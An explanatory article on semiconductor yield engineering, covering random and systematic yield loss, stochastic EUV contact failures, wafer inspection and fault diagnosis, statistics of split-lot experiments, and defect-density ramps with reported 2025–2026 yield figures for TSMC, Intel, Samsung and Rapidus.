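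Suppose that 72% of single dies work, and that both dies work in 57.6% of pairs. Dividing the pair yield by the single-die yield gives r, the random part of the yield, as 0.8. The systematic part, Ys, is then 0.72/0.8, or 90%. For a die of 1 cm², the defect density D0 is −ln(0.8), or about 0.22 per cm².

The split helps a company decide what to work on. In this example, halving D0 would raise the yield to 80.5%, and removing all the systematic loss would raise it to 80%. A die four times as large with the same Ys would yield 37%. Halving D0 would raise that to 58%, but removing all the systematic loss would raise it only to 41%.

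The calculation assumes that random defects hit neighbouring dies independently and that systematic loss makes both dies of a pair fail together. But many systematic faults can affect only one die of a pair. If a weak contact fails in one die out of ten, anywhere on the wafer, the pairs yield 0.72², or 51.8%. The calculation then gives a Ys of 100%, and engineers would clean tools when they should be correcting the layout.

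Clustered defects cause the opposite error. On a wafer with no systematic loss and an average of 0.4 killing defects per die, clustered with α = 2 over areas larger than the groups, single dies yield 69.4% and pairs 51.0%. These yields give a Ys of 94.5%, although the true value is 100%. Adding larger groups increases the error. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the yields for groups of one to eight dies gives a Ys of 79%. De Vries and Volf (2004), in *Simplified implementation of the windowing method for systematic and random yield calculation*, found that such fits can be highly inaccurate when defects cluster, and that using only two points gave the best results.

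Leachman points out another weakness of the method, which is that it counts some edge losses as random because they are larger on wafers with large dies. The notes describe an alternative that starts from the average yield at each die position over many wafers. In an example with 755 wafers, the best of 372 positions away from the edge yielded 57%. If all 372 positions were equally good, the best should still be about 2.8 standard deviations above their average by chance, or five percentage points here. Random defects alone would therefore give a yield of about 52%. The actual average was 43%, so Ys was 83%. This alternative treats edge losses and sudden contamination events as systematic.

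Leachman applied the alternative method to 11 products from five companies, surveyed in 2002 and 2003. Systematic loss was larger than random loss in eight products, equal in one and smaller in two. The products were made on 130 to 350 nm processes, so the proportions may be different today. The split between systematic and random loss is still in use. SemiWiki describes a recent yield model from imec, a Belgian chip research centre, that multiplies systematic yield by random yield and is meant to account for chance failures in EUV lithography.

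### Chance failures in extreme ultraviolet lithography

In EUV lithography, a contact hole sometimes fails to open, or two holes merge, even when the mask, machine and recipe are as intended. These failures are partly random, because nobody can predict which hole will fail, and partly systematic, because engineers can change how often holes fail by adjusting the dose (the light energy per unit of area) or the layout.

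One cause is that light arrives as separate photons. An EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts, about 14 times as much as a photon of 193 nm light, so the same dose contains one fourteenth as many photons. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Film-Formation-Related Defects in EUV Photoresists for Sub-3 nm Nodes*, give the average number that reach an area A at a dose D:

N = D·A·λ/(h·c)

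Here λ is the wavelength, h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. The energy of one photon is h·c/λ, or 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The actual count varies around N with a standard deviation of √N, so the relative spread is 1/√N. The resist absorbs only some of the photons, and only those can change it. The table assumes that it absorbs a fifth.

| Hole width | Dose | Photons arriving | Photons absorbed | Relative spread |
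|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 nm | 89 mJ/cm² | 23,000 | 4,600 | 1.5% |
| 14 nm | 40 mJ/cm² | 4,200 | 840 | 3.5% |

Even these small spreads matter because a chip can have ten billion holes, which makes rare extremes important, as they are in memory cells. If the photon counts follow a bell curve, the lowest count among 1,000 holes is about three standard deviations below the average, and the lowest among ten billion is about 6.4 below. For the 14 nm hole, those counts are about 11% and 22% below the intended number of photons.

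*Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* (2024) states that large-scale production of logic chips needs a contact failure rate below 3 × 10⁻¹¹. At that rate, a chip with ten billion contacts has 0.3 failed ones on average, and the Poisson model gives a yield of 74%. At one failure per million contacts, the same chip would have 10,000 failures.

The resist adds randomness of its own. An absorbed photon knocks out an electron, which sets off a shower of slower electrons. As *Quantum Simulations for Extreme Ultraviolet Photolithography* (2026) explains, these electrons drive much of the chemical change and also blur the pattern. The reactive molecules in the resist are unevenly spread too, and *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024) describes how this unevenness combines with the variation in photons. If the two sources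 are independent, their relative spreads combine as

total spread = √(photon spread² + resist spread²)

If the photons contribute 3.5% and the resist contributes, say, 5%, the total is 6.1%. More light would then help only a little, because it reduces only the photon contribution.

Even a bell curve underestimates how many contact holes will have extreme sizes. *Comparative stochastic process variation bands for N7 N5 and N3 at EUV* simulated a million contact holes for each combination of resist and process node. The distribution of hole sizes became more lopsided, with more extreme values, as the dose fell or the blur increased.

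In recent measurements, the smallest patterns were far from the required rate. Chen, in *Explaining ppm-level Stochastic Defectivity in a 3nm Via EUV Lithography Process*, reports imec results from 2025 for holes 22 nm wide, spaced 40 nm from centre to centre. At a dose of about 89 mJ/cm², holes went missing or merged at a rate of the order of one per million. Raising the dose leaves fewer holes missing but makes more of them merge. Chen also cites work by Samsung and ASML in which failure rates differed a hundredfold between patterns under the same conditions.

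A failure rate of one per million is more than 30,000 times the limit for logic production. Companies do sell chips made with EUV, so the rate on their products must be much lower, probably because designers use larger or more widely spaced holes where they can.

Changing the mask also helps. Ordinary mask corrections are designed to get the average shape right. Siemens and imec developed corrections that also account for chance variation, accepting slightly larger errors in average edge position in return for fewer failures. These corrections cut failure rates on imec's wafers by a factor of at least 10 to 100, according to Latypov in *Siemens-imec collaboration reduces stochastic failures in EUV lithography by orders of magnitude*. Siemens sells the software, but the result is based on electron microscope measurements of wafers.

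Software like this needs wafer data for calibration, because theory alone predicts failure rates poorly. Chen notes that estimates which treat each molecule-sized spot of resist independently are many orders of magnitude too low. Chen's model comes close to the imec figures by assuming that a spot fails when at least two spots in its immediate neighbourhood have the wrong exposure. Changing that threshold to one or three shifts the prediction by orders of magnitude, and Chen already knew the measured rate when comparing the options.

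### Inspecting wafers for defects

Engineers start tracing a fault by looking for visible defects while the wafer is still in production. Optical inspection tools shine light on the wafer and compare each die with its neighbours. They are fast but can't resolve the smallest features, so a missing hole shows up only as a faint change in the reflected light. Electron-beam tools can resolve individual holes but cover the wafer much more slowly.

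Electron-beam tools are too slow to scan whole wafers, so factories use them on small samples or on places that an optical tool has flagged. Suppose an optical tool reads ten billion points per second, each 50 nm wide, and an electron-beam tool reads 100 million points per second, each 5 nm wide. The optical tool would scan a 300 mm wafer in under an hour, while the electron-beam tool would take about 11 months.

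Small samples are enough for common failures. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one hole per million is missing, engineers have to inspect three million holes and find none missing. On a 40 nm grid, the electron-beam tool in this example could do that in two seconds. To show that the rate is below 3 × 10⁻¹¹, they would have to inspect 100 billion holes, again with none missing, which would take 18 hours for one layer.

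In Semiconductor Digest's *EUV lithography sailing along the stochastic cliffs*, Peter De Bisschop of imec called it an open question whether optical tools could detect a single missing contact. Because electron-beam inspection is slow, according to the article, engineers measure failure rates under conditions where failures are common and extend the trend by a few orders of magnitude, which appears to give a reasonable forecast. For newer EUV machines that print finer patterns, imec chose electron beams as the main tool for inspecting small contact holes, with a goal of one defect per million holes (imec's *Preparing High NA EUV for high-volume manufacturing*). For lines, it combines optical and electron-beam tools.

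Many visible defects do no harm, so engineers compare the inspection map with the final test results. If dies with a certain defect type yield 30% and dies without it yield 75%, the defect kills 1 − 30/75, or 60%, of the dies that would otherwise have worked. Engineers call this the kill rate and use it to decide which defects to work on first. They can't calculate it for buried faults that the inspection tools miss, such as residue under a nanosheet.

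### Locating faults electrically

Electrical test structures can check millions of features in one measurement. A serpentine is a long wire folded back and forth, and if no current flows through it, the wire is broken somewhere. A fork has two sets of interleaved wires that should not touch, so any current between them means material has bridged a gap. imec (2025) tested both on lines spaced 20 nm apart, centre to centre, and more than 90% passed, according to van Gerven.

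Estimating the number of breaks on a chip from such a figure requires knowing the length of wire in each test structure. If 90% of serpentines one metre long conduct, the process leaves an average of about one break per 9.5 metres of wire. A square centimetre filled with wires at a 20 nm pitch contains 5 kilometres of wire, so it would have about 500 breaks.

Factories place other test structures in the strips between dies where the saw will later cut. Leachman describes testing some of them just after the first metal layer, then testing more fully at the end of the process. The early test can reveal a transistor fault weeks before the wafer is finished. Wong describes a neural network that could extract more information from this early test. The network inferred the resistance of two contacts from the voltage curve of one inverter, the simplest logic circuit. It was trained on circuit simulations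 and also worked on measured curves, but these came from separate components on a circuit board with added resistors, not from a wafer.

Engineers test every cell in a memory array and plot the failed ones on a map of the array. A single failed cell suggests a small local defect, a failed row suggests a broken wire, and two failed neighbouring cells suggest a fault in a contact they share. The method does not work when the circuits that address the cells fail, because the whole block then stops responding.

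Logic circuits have no such grid. Designers connect the storage elements in chains so that a tester can load a pattern, run the circuit briefly and read the result. Diagnosis software then works out which faults could have produced the wrong values. Software that also uses the physical layout reduces the suspect area by up to 85%, according to *Root Cause Deconvolution* (Eide, 2014), a white paper from Mentor Graphics, which sold such software. With results from many failed dies, engineers can look for a layout feature that appears among the suspects more often than expected by chance.

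### From a pattern on the wafer to a tool

The positions of failed dies on the wafer also give clues to the cause. A ring can come from a badly calibrated tool or from gas escaping from a film. Finger shapes that reach in from the edge can mean that a film is lifting, sometimes because an earlier clean was too harsh. A checkerboard that repeats with each exposure points to lithography, and whole rows of failed dies can result from a problem with the test machine. Edge loss was the most common pattern at all five companies in Leachman's survey. It is hard to fix because engineers have to adjust the lithography, etch, deposition and polishing recipes together.

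Engineers then look for a tool that the bad wafers have in common. They compare the wafers' histories, including which chamber processed them at each step, how long they waited between steps and how recently each tool had been serviced.

Coincidences are a serious problem here, partly because wafers travel in batches. Suppose 75 bad wafers came from three batches, and each batch went through one of two tools at each of 1,000 steps. The chance that all three batches used the same tool at a given step is one in four, so about 250 steps would show a perfect match between the bad wafers and a single tool. Engineers can narrow the list with more batches, or with the shape of the failure pattern if only some tools could produce it. They still have to prove the cause with a controlled test on wafers.

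Physical analysis can show what went wrong in a die. An engineer cuts a thin slice through the suspected spot and examines it under an electron microscope. The slice is tiny, so the engineer has to know where to cut. Siemens' *A new way to solve systematic failures and boost yield* calls the method slow and costly, and notes that engineers can't examine enough dies this way to measure how much a fault reduces yield.

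Factories add up the estimated loss from every known cause and compare the total with the actual loss. The unexplained remainder can be large because some faults are much harder to confirm than others. Inspection tools and memory maps are good at finding particles, but other faults often disable whole memory blocks or are hard to see in a cross-section. One company said in the survey, "We work on the problems that we can see." Leachman thinks the difficulty of confirming some faults is an important reason why some companies underestimated their systematic loss.

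Leachman's survey also found losses that left no pattern. At four of the five companies, yield improved when factories sent each wafer through the same exposure machine for all its critical layers. The gain was spread across many types of failure, and the companies could not name a specific fault that the change had removed. Leachman concluded that the losses came from variation within each die, which factories did not detect because they measured at too few points.

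### What machine learning adds

Machine learning is already good at recognising patterns of failed dies. Most studies use two public collections of wafer maps. WM-811K has 811,457 maps from a real production line, of which about 172,000 have labels such as "centre", "ring" or "scratch". MixedWM38 covers 38 patterns, including combinations. *Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (Dekhovich, Smith and Soloviev, 2026) describes a system that examines a map piece by piece and stops when it has enough information. It reached 98.4% accuracy on MixedWM38. In scanning simulated by dividing up existing maps, it cut scanning time by about 40%, but it has yet to show the same saving on an inspection tool.

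Accuracy is a limited measure when the labels are uncertain. Chu and Chung (2026), in *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support*, note that some WM-811K maps labelled "centre" could equally be labelled as rings. For each map, their system gives one label, gives two plausible labels or sends the map to an engineer. A factory would probably find this more useful than slightly higher accuracy, since a wrong label can send engineers to the wrong tool. The system also recognised defects on WM-811K better than conventional classifiers.

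Other systems also suggest a cause. Kaushik built one that classifies an image, looks up similar past cases and the tool's recent alarms, and writes a failure report with proposed recipe changes. The process takes 48 seconds. The classifier was right on 92.1% of 140 test images, but with so few images the true accuracy could be four or five percentage points higher or lower. Of the 930 images in the full collection, 318 were synthetic and the rest came from the two public collections.

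The accuracy figure measures only how well the system recognizes patterns. A language model wrote the explanations in Kaushik's data, and Kaushik checked that they were plausible. Another language model, GPT-4o, graded the system's reasoning. Adding tool data and past cases raised the grade by 0.86 on a scale from 1 to 5. The higher grade does not show that the reports identified the right cause, and the synthetic images had no real fault to identify.

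Xu and Lian (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *WaferSAGE*. They work at a Shanghai chipmaker and trained a small model that a factory can run on its own computers, so that confidential images never leave the site. It scored 6.49 out of 10 on questions about 54 public wafer maps, compared with 7.15 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. But Gemini 3 Flash had drafted the reference answers, which people then checked, so the comparison may favour Gemini. Both models scored at least as well on causes as on the location of the defects, although Xu and Lian treat causes as "more speculative". This can happen because a model can score well by giving a typical explanation for a pattern, whether or not it is true of that wafer.

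All four studies tested their systems on public or synthetic wafer maps, not on live production. Newer language models would probably suggest better explanations, since they contain more knowledge of the chemistry and physics involved. To check these explanations, researchers would need cases whose causes engineers had confirmed, along with the tool histories and measurements from the time. Companies keep such records secret. Wong adds that examples stay scarce because a new process runs few wafers while its yield is low and makes few bad dies once it runs many.

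According to Kaushik, a complete failure analysis takes days to weeks, of which expert review and writing can take several hours, so even a correct report saves only part of the time. A system that ranked the suspects well could save more, because engineers would cut fewer cross-sections in the wrong place. To measure that saving, a factory would have to count the cross-sections its engineers needed with and without the system.

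## Testing a fix on a noisy production line

After engineers trace a yield loss to a likely cause, they still have to show that their fix works. Chip factories make no change to a process until an experiment supports it, according to *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation* (Bohn and Lapré, 2011). The usual experiment is a split lot, in which engineers run the changed step on some wafers from a single batch, or lot, and the old step on the rest as a control, then compare the two groups.

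Yield varies from wafer to wafer for reasons unrelated to the fix being tested, and this noise can easily hide a real gain or make a useless change look good. In *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1995), Roger Bohn used yield data from five factories to simulate identical experiments in each. In four of the five, engineers would have overlooked a 3% yield improvement more than 20% of the time. In *The impact of process noise on VLSI process improvement* (1995), Bohn described some experiments as "little better than coin flipping". The factories ran 1990s processes, so noise levels may be different today.

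Bohn and Lapré judge an experiment by its speed, its cost, the quality of the idea, the size of the effect compared with the noise, and its fidelity, meaning how closely the test resembles real production. Engineers usually have to give up some of one to get more of another.

### Measuring early or waiting for the finished chip

Bohn and Lapré give the example of a process with 30 layers that take two days each. Engineers suspect that a fault in layer 10 makes the chips slow, and they use a model of the process to find a possible fix. They take a production lot that has just completed layer 9 and give 14 wafers the new treatment and the other 10 the old one. Using a lot already in progress saves the 18 days that the first nine layers take.

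If the engineers wait for finished chips, layers 10 to 30 take another 42 days, and set-up and testing add a few more. The difference in speed between the two groups then includes normal variation from every layer, most of it unrelated to the fix.

Engineers can instead measure the wafers right after layer 10. Most chip designs include test structures for this purpose. The result arrives within days and contains much less noise. If all 30 layers contributed equally and independently to the variation, the standard deviation from a single layer would be 1/√30, or 18%, of the total. The number of wafers needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so the test would need only a thirtieth as many.

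A short-loop experiment covers only part of the process. In a comment published in *Chasing the noise in industrial A/B testing* (Gelman, 2018), Bohn recalled that most good experiments in chip factories were of this kind, and that getting results ten times faster was easy. The engineers measured something like a line width and used a model to estimate its effect on yield.

The model that links the test structure to the chip may be wrong, and a later step may interact with the change. For example, a thinner film could lower the resistance in layer 10 but crack when the factory heats the wafer for layer 20. Engineers therefore still check the finished chips from the first production lots made with the new method. If the speed has not improved as expected, they have to revise the model.

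Bohn and Lapré describe a case of low fidelity at Bekaert, a maker of steel wire. When Bekaert applied results from its central laboratories in its factories, the factories' progress slowed on average, because the laboratory set-ups were too unlike the production lines. Bekaert moved most of its experiments to a special line inside its home factory.

### How many wafers a test needs

Some faults show up only in the yield of finished dies, and for those the noise determines the size of the test. To compare two equal groups, engineers need this many wafers in each:

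n = 2(zα/2 + zβ)²σ²/δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of yield between wafers and δ is the gain the engineers want to detect. The term zα/2, a single symbol, depends on how often they are willing to mistake a useless change for a real difference. It is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level. The term zβ depends on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real gain, and is 0.84 for 80% power. The table assumes that yields within a lot have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

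| True gain in yield | Wafers in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 2 points | 98 |
| 1 point | 392 |
| 0.2 points | about 9,800 |

With the same noise, a single lot split into 14 and 10 wafers would detect a 2-point gain only about one time in six. The groups would have to differ by at least 4 points to pass the test, so a 2-point gain could pass only when chance made it look at least twice as large. Engineers who trusted such results would regularly overestimate how much their fixes helped.

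Bohn estimated that in the 1990s a 0.2% yield gain could be worth a few million dollars to a factory, but said there was little hope of detecting an effect much below 1%. A 1% gain from one experiment would have been spectacular at the time.

Large tests are expensive. Futurum Group's *Rapidus’ IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts the price of an advanced wafer at $20,000 to $30,000, so the 196 wafers needed to detect a 2-point gain would sell for about $4 million to $6 million. The factory can recover part of that by selling the good dies. Bohn and Lapré value one point of yield at millions of dollars a month, so a factory in full production could soon earn the money back. A development line that starts a few lots a week would need most of its capacity for this one test.

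The number of wafers needed for a test is inversely proportional to δ², so a fix that raises yield by 4 points needs a quarter as many wafers as one that raises it by 2. Careful diagnosis beforehand leads to more effective fixes, which saves wafers as well as engineers' time.

Engineers can also reduce the noise. Patterson (2003), in *Use of a by-wafer yield model for improved signal to noise*, proposed setting aside part of each wafer for structures that detect random defects. Engineers can use these structures to estimate each wafer's random loss and filter it out when testing a fix for a systematic fault. If random loss caused three quarters of the variance, removing it would cut the 98 wafers needed to about 25. However, the structures take up wafer area that could otherwise be used for chips.

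### Why wafers from one lot are not independent

The formula assumes that each wafer adds new information. But wafers in a lot wait in the same queues, share cleaning baths and furnaces, and often meet the same chamber conditions. Potts, Hildreth and Nair (2022), in *Impacts of Nested Variance Components on Semiconductor Electrical Test Sampling*, explain that some tools work on part of a wafer at a time, some on a whole wafer and some on a batch, which creates separate variation between sites, wafers and lots. For L lots of m wafers each, the variance of the average yield is

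σ²(lot)/L + σ²(wafer)/(L·m)

Adding wafers to a lot shrinks only the second term. If lots also differ by 5 points, a full lot of 25 wafers is as informative about the process average as two wafers from different lots.

An engineer who overlooks the differences between lots can badly misjudge a treatment. Suppose one lot gets a new treatment that does nothing, and the next lot gets the old one. Chance differences between lots will typically separate their averages by about 7 points. A standard test that treats the 50 wafers as independent is based on a typical difference of only 1.4 points, so the useless treatment would appear statistically significant about 70% of the time.

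Potts and colleagues at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries ran into the same problem in simulation. When they took five wafers from one lot, even a statistical method designed for nested variation produced too many false alarms, because one lot gives no information about how much lots differ. Taking one wafer from each of five lots fixed the false alarms but left too little power. They needed about 16 lots to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a standard deviation.

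Splitting each lot avoids much of this trouble, since both groups share whatever is unusual about the lot and it cancels out when they are compared. The 98 wafers per group then fit into eight split lots. Using several lots also guards against adopting a fix that works only under one lot's conditions. Engineers still have to choose at random which wafers get the new treatment. If the first 14 wafers get it and the chamber warms up during the run, they can't separate the effect of the treatment from that of the warming. A furnace that heats the whole lot at once is harder to test, because the two groups need separate runs and any difference between the runs looks like an effect of the change.

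### Using production data instead

A factory already records settings, measurements and yields for every wafer. Engineers can search these records for settings associated with high yield, at little cost and with very large samples. Bohn and Lapré call this a natural experiment. It is limited to variation that has already occurred, so it can't test a new material or a setting far outside the normal range.

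Such a search can also mistake coincidence for cause. *Empirical results on the relationship between die yield and cycle time* uses data from four factories to examine whether lots that spend longer in the factory yield less. Averaging yield and cycle time over periods exaggerated the link, which was often insignificant among individual lots. One possible reason is that a factory gets faster and cleaner as it matures, so both figures improve even if neither affects the other. A manager who relied on the averages might have paid to speed up lots without raising yield. Production data are more useful for finding possible causes, which engineers can then test with a split lot.

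Evolutionary operation combines the two approaches. The factory deliberately makes changes small enough that the wafers can still be sold, and engineers compare the results over a long period. A factory that starts 20,000 wafers a month could in principle detect the 0.2-point gain in the table with about one month's output. Bohn and Lapré know of little use of it in factories, although internet companies routinely test their websites this way.

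### Rushed lots and parallel tests

Engineers can get an answer sooner by running a test as a hot lot, which goes to the front of the queue at every tool. Bohn and Lapré estimate that this roughly halves the time to a result, so a hot lot might save 60 days in a 120-day process. But hot lots delay the others. If a tenth of all lots in that process were hot and the tools stayed equally busy, the rest would take about a week longer on average. Factories therefore limit the number of hot lots. A development project might get five normal lots and two hot ones a week, and its engineers decide which tests to run as hot lots.

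Even a hot lot usually takes more than a month, so factories run many tests side by side. Bohn and Lapré say that one factory could have 50 in progress. Parallel tests use the waiting time well, but engineers have to choose all of them before seeing any results. Running tests one after another lets each result guide the next test, but the team has to wait a full cycle time for every answer that needs finished wafers.

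Running many small tests also produces false successes. Suppose engineers test 50 proposed changes, of which five raise yield by 2 points and 45 do nothing. With a 14-and-10 wafer split for each test, they would on average find 0.8 real improvements and accept 1.1 useless changes. With 98 wafers in each group, they would find four real improvements and still accept 1.1 useless changes, but the tests would take 9,800 wafers. The odds are worse in a mature process because most new ideas would lower the yield, as Bohn and Lapré point out.

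Factorial experiments get more information from the same wafers by testing several changes together. To test two changes, engineers split the wafers into four groups of 49. One group gets neither change, one gets both, and the other two get one change each. Engineers can then compare the 98 wafers that got a given change with the 98 that didn't, so testing the second change needs no extra wafers. They can also check whether the changes interfere with each other, though less precisely.

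Factories use a smaller share of their wafers for experiments as a process matures. Bohn and Lapré describe a normal pattern in which factories run only experiments at first, then set a quota of perhaps 5% of wafers, and run no experiments near the end of the process's life.

### Rapidus and single-wafer processing

Rapidus hopes to shorten experiments by processing wafers one at a time. Large chipmakers already do this for patterning, plasma etching and atomic layer deposition, but they use batches for steps such as oxidation, implantation, cleaning and annealing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*. Rapidus plans to process wafers singly in those steps too. According to a company description carried by SemiWiki, engineers can adjust the process on one wafer, inspect that wafer and, if the change works, apply it to the wafers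 that follow.

Single-wafer processing should make split-lot experiments cleaner, because engineers could vary a cleaning or annealing step from wafer to wafer without separate batch runs. It would also give them more data on each wafer. But inspecting one wafer is enough only for quantities with little noise, such as film thickness. If yield varies between wafers with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a single wafer's yield would have to change by about 10 points to stand out.

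Single-wafer tools are more complex, and some process fewer wafers per hour. If a bath cleans 25 wafers in 15 minutes, a single-wafer tool has to clean one every 36 seconds to keep up, or the factory has to buy more tools. Tom's Hardware notes that lower throughput could lengthen production cycles, which Rapidus intends to shorten.

Rapidus's target cycle time of 50 days, against a typical 120, would allow about seven successive full-length experiments a year instead of three. Slides by Ishimaru support the target with a simulation in which processing every wafer one at a time cut cycle time by up to 60%. A 60% cut would reduce 120 days to 48. But the simulation comes from a paper that Koike, now the company's president, presented in 2000, when processes were much simpler.

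Rapidus has not published a measured cycle time for finished wafers. The closest figure is the 12 days to working transistors reported by Converge Digest. Between that result in July 2025 and the reports of missing SRAM in November 2026, a factory on a 50-day cycle could have run nearly ten full experiments in a row. If the account by Shilov and others is right, either turnaround has been slower than the target or repeated trials have not yet solved the problem.

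## How fast defect density falls during a ramp

Every successful fix lowers the defect density (D0) of a new process a little. D0 usually falls steeply at first, then declines slowly for a long time. Early on, a few faults cause much of the yield loss, and they are easy to notice because they ruin so many dies. Once engineers fix those, the remaining loss comes from many rarer faults, which are harder to find, and fixing each one recovers less yield.

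### A simple model of the curve

A common way to describe this shape is

D(t) = D∞ + (D1 − D∞)·exp(−t/τ)

Here t is the number of months since measurements began, and D(t) is the defect density at that time. D1 is the starting defect density, and D∞ is the floor that the process approaches but never reaches. The time constant τ is the number of months it takes for the gap between D(t) and the floor to shrink to 37% of its earlier size. The formula assumes that engineers remove the same fraction of the remaining removable defects every month.

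The table uses a D1 of 1 per cm², a D∞ of 0.1 per cm² and a τ of 8 months, with yields from the Poisson model.

| Months | D0 per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² die | Yield of an 8 cm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 37% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.53 | 59% | 1.5% |
| 12 | 0.30 | 74% | 9% |
| 24 | 0.14 | 87% | 31% |
| 36 | 0.11 | 90% | 41% |

The small die gets most of its improvement in the first year, while the large die gets most of it later. This is one reason to start a new process with phone chips and add large AI processors once D0 has fallen further.

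Real ramps are less smooth. D0 can drop suddenly when engineers fix a major fault, and rise again when the factory adds tools or a product with an unfamiliar layout.

It is also hard to tell from early data where defect density will level off. Suppose two processes both start at 1 per cm² and reach 0.525 after six months, but their floors are 0.05 and 0.2. After three months, the yields of their 1 cm² dies differ by less than one percentage point, which normal variation between wafers would easily hide. After two years, an 8 cm² die yields 42% on the process with the lower floor and 17% on the other. A forecast for large processors based on early results from small dies can therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more.

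### TSMC's published curves

In April 2025 TSMC showed customers how defect density (D0) had changed on N7, N5, N3 and N2, with the curves aligned at the start of mass production. The chart runs from three quarters before that date to six quarters after it. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density*, D0 fell on every process as production grew. It fell fastest at first on N5 and more gradually on N7.

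N2 was then two quarters from mass production, and TSMC reported a lower D0 for it than for the three older processes at the same stage. N2 had started with more defects than N5 but improved quickly. This was a good result for TSMC's first process with nanosheet transistors. But the N2 curve covered only about one quarter, so it couldn't show how the process would behave in volume production.

The chart gives relative values, so readers can't use it to calculate the yield of a die. Tom's Hardware also used an AI image generator to redraw it, so it is unwise to measure slopes from that version. The curves are aligned at the start of mass production, and TSMC decides when to declare that. If a company waits until D0 is low before starting production, its curve looks better at "quarter zero" even if its engineers learned no faster.

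### Intel's 18A process

Intel has mostly described progress on 18A in words rather than numbers. HotHardware's *Intel Teases Panther Lake Launch As 18A Chip Yield Update Shows Strength* quotes John Pitzer, Intel's head of investor relations, as saying late in 2025 that Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive that March, was unhappy with the yields and with how erratically they improved. Pitzer added that Intel now had a predictable path for Panther Lake, its first PC processor made with 18A.

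Intel was still cautious at that point. In October 2025, chief financial officer David Zinsner called yields "adequate to address the supply" (quoted in The Next Platform's *Fixing Intel Foundry Is Like Stopping Tripping Down The Stairs*, 2025). Management did not expect yields to reach the industry's usual level until 2027 (Chen, *Intel's pivotal 18A process is making steady progress, but still lags behind*).

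In January 2026, Tan said that yields matched Intel's plan but were below where he wanted them (Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026)). By April, yields were ahead of plan, according to the next edition of Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026). In July, Zinsner reported that 18A output had grown by more than 50% in one quarter and that the main Panther Lake model cost about half as much to make as at the start of the year (Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026)).

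Tan said on 18 November 2026, at the TomorrowX conference in Austin, that Intel 18A's yield was 70%, according to DIGITIMES's *陳立武：英特爾18A良率達70% 導入14A後英特爾有信心超趕AMD* (2026) and Shilov's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (2026). 凤凰网's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026) points out that he didn't explain whether this meant dies that function, dies that also meet their speed and power targets, or dies that Intel can sell. People in the industry would normally take it to mean dies that function. We also can't calculate D0 from the figure without the die size.

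Outside estimates were higher and came earlier. In July 2026, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) relayed a rumour of an 85% yield and traced it to a research note from the investment bank KeyBanc. If both numbers are right, they probably refer to different dies or different definitions of yield. At the same D0, the Poisson model gives 85% for one die and 70% for a die with 2.2 times the area. Otherwise, the 85% estimate was too high, since Intel reported rising yields throughout the year.

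A separate report that month concerned variation between wafers. Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims*, reports production of up to 15,000 wafers a month at both of Intel's sites. TechNews' *英特爾先進製程傳報捷，Intel 18A 製程良率提升，Intel 14A 估 2029 年量產* (2026) cites a BlueFin Research Partners report that Intel had overcome its 18A yield problems. Less variation would also have made later fixes easier to test.

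The finances have improved more slowly than the yield. Intel's foundry business, which runs its factories, lost $2.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and $2.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026. It lost another $1.9 billion in the third quarter, when Intel reported cutting 18A costs by 40% (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). Intel has also signed its first outside customer for 18A, which will use an improved version called 18A-P. Intel did not name the company (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*).

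### Samsung's 2 nm process

The available yield figures for Samsung's 2 nm process are press estimates. 鲍's *三星电子2纳米良率接近60%，剑指台积电力争科技巨头订单* repeats figures that unnamed insiders gave to the South Korean outlet ChosunBiz in September 2026. The insiders put the yield at about 30% in mid-2025, in the fifties in January 2026, about 55% in August and close to 60% by late September. Samsung's first product on the process was the Exynos 2600, a phone processor that it began selling in some Galaxy S26 phones early in 2026.

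If these figures all describe the same die, the Poisson model gives the percentage change in D0 without the die's area, which cancels out. If the January yield was 50%, D0 fell by 42% in about six months and by another 26% in the following eight. That fits a steep fall followed by a slower one, but four rounded numbers from anonymous sources aren't enough to establish the curve's shape.

Samsung's 2 nm yield was still a concern at the end of 2026. In August, *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* (Wang, 2026) reported that Samsung's contract chipmaking business could soon run near full capacity. In October, *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) reported that Samsung still had to achieve competitive 2 nm yields at its factory in Taylor, Texas. Amazon and Google were reportedly considering Samsung as a manufacturer in December, but *TSMC’s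 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* (Lee, 2026) still treated yield as the main condition.

### What 7% a month means

Pitzer also said that yield on a new ramp improves by about 7% a month on average across the industry, and that Panther Lake was now on that curve. In the full statement, printed by HotHardware, Pitzer doesn't specify whether 7% means relative growth or percentage points. At 7% relative growth, a yield of 30% would rise to 32.1% after one month and reach 60% after about ten months. At 7 percentage points a month, it would rise to 37% after one month and reach 60% in just over four months.

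Tan gave the 70% figure about a year after Pitzer's statement, and it fits relative growth of 7% a month better than a gain of 7 percentage points a month. Relative growth at that rate multiplies yield by 2.25 in twelve months, so Panther Lake would have started at about 31%. At 7 points a month, yield would go from zero to 70% in ten months, and Intel was already making Panther Lake for sale when Pitzer spoke, so its yield was already above zero. Yield could have risen by 7 points a month for a while and then slowed, but Intel described continuing improvement through July 2026. The comparison assumes that Tan's figure applies to Panther Lake, which Tan didn't specify.

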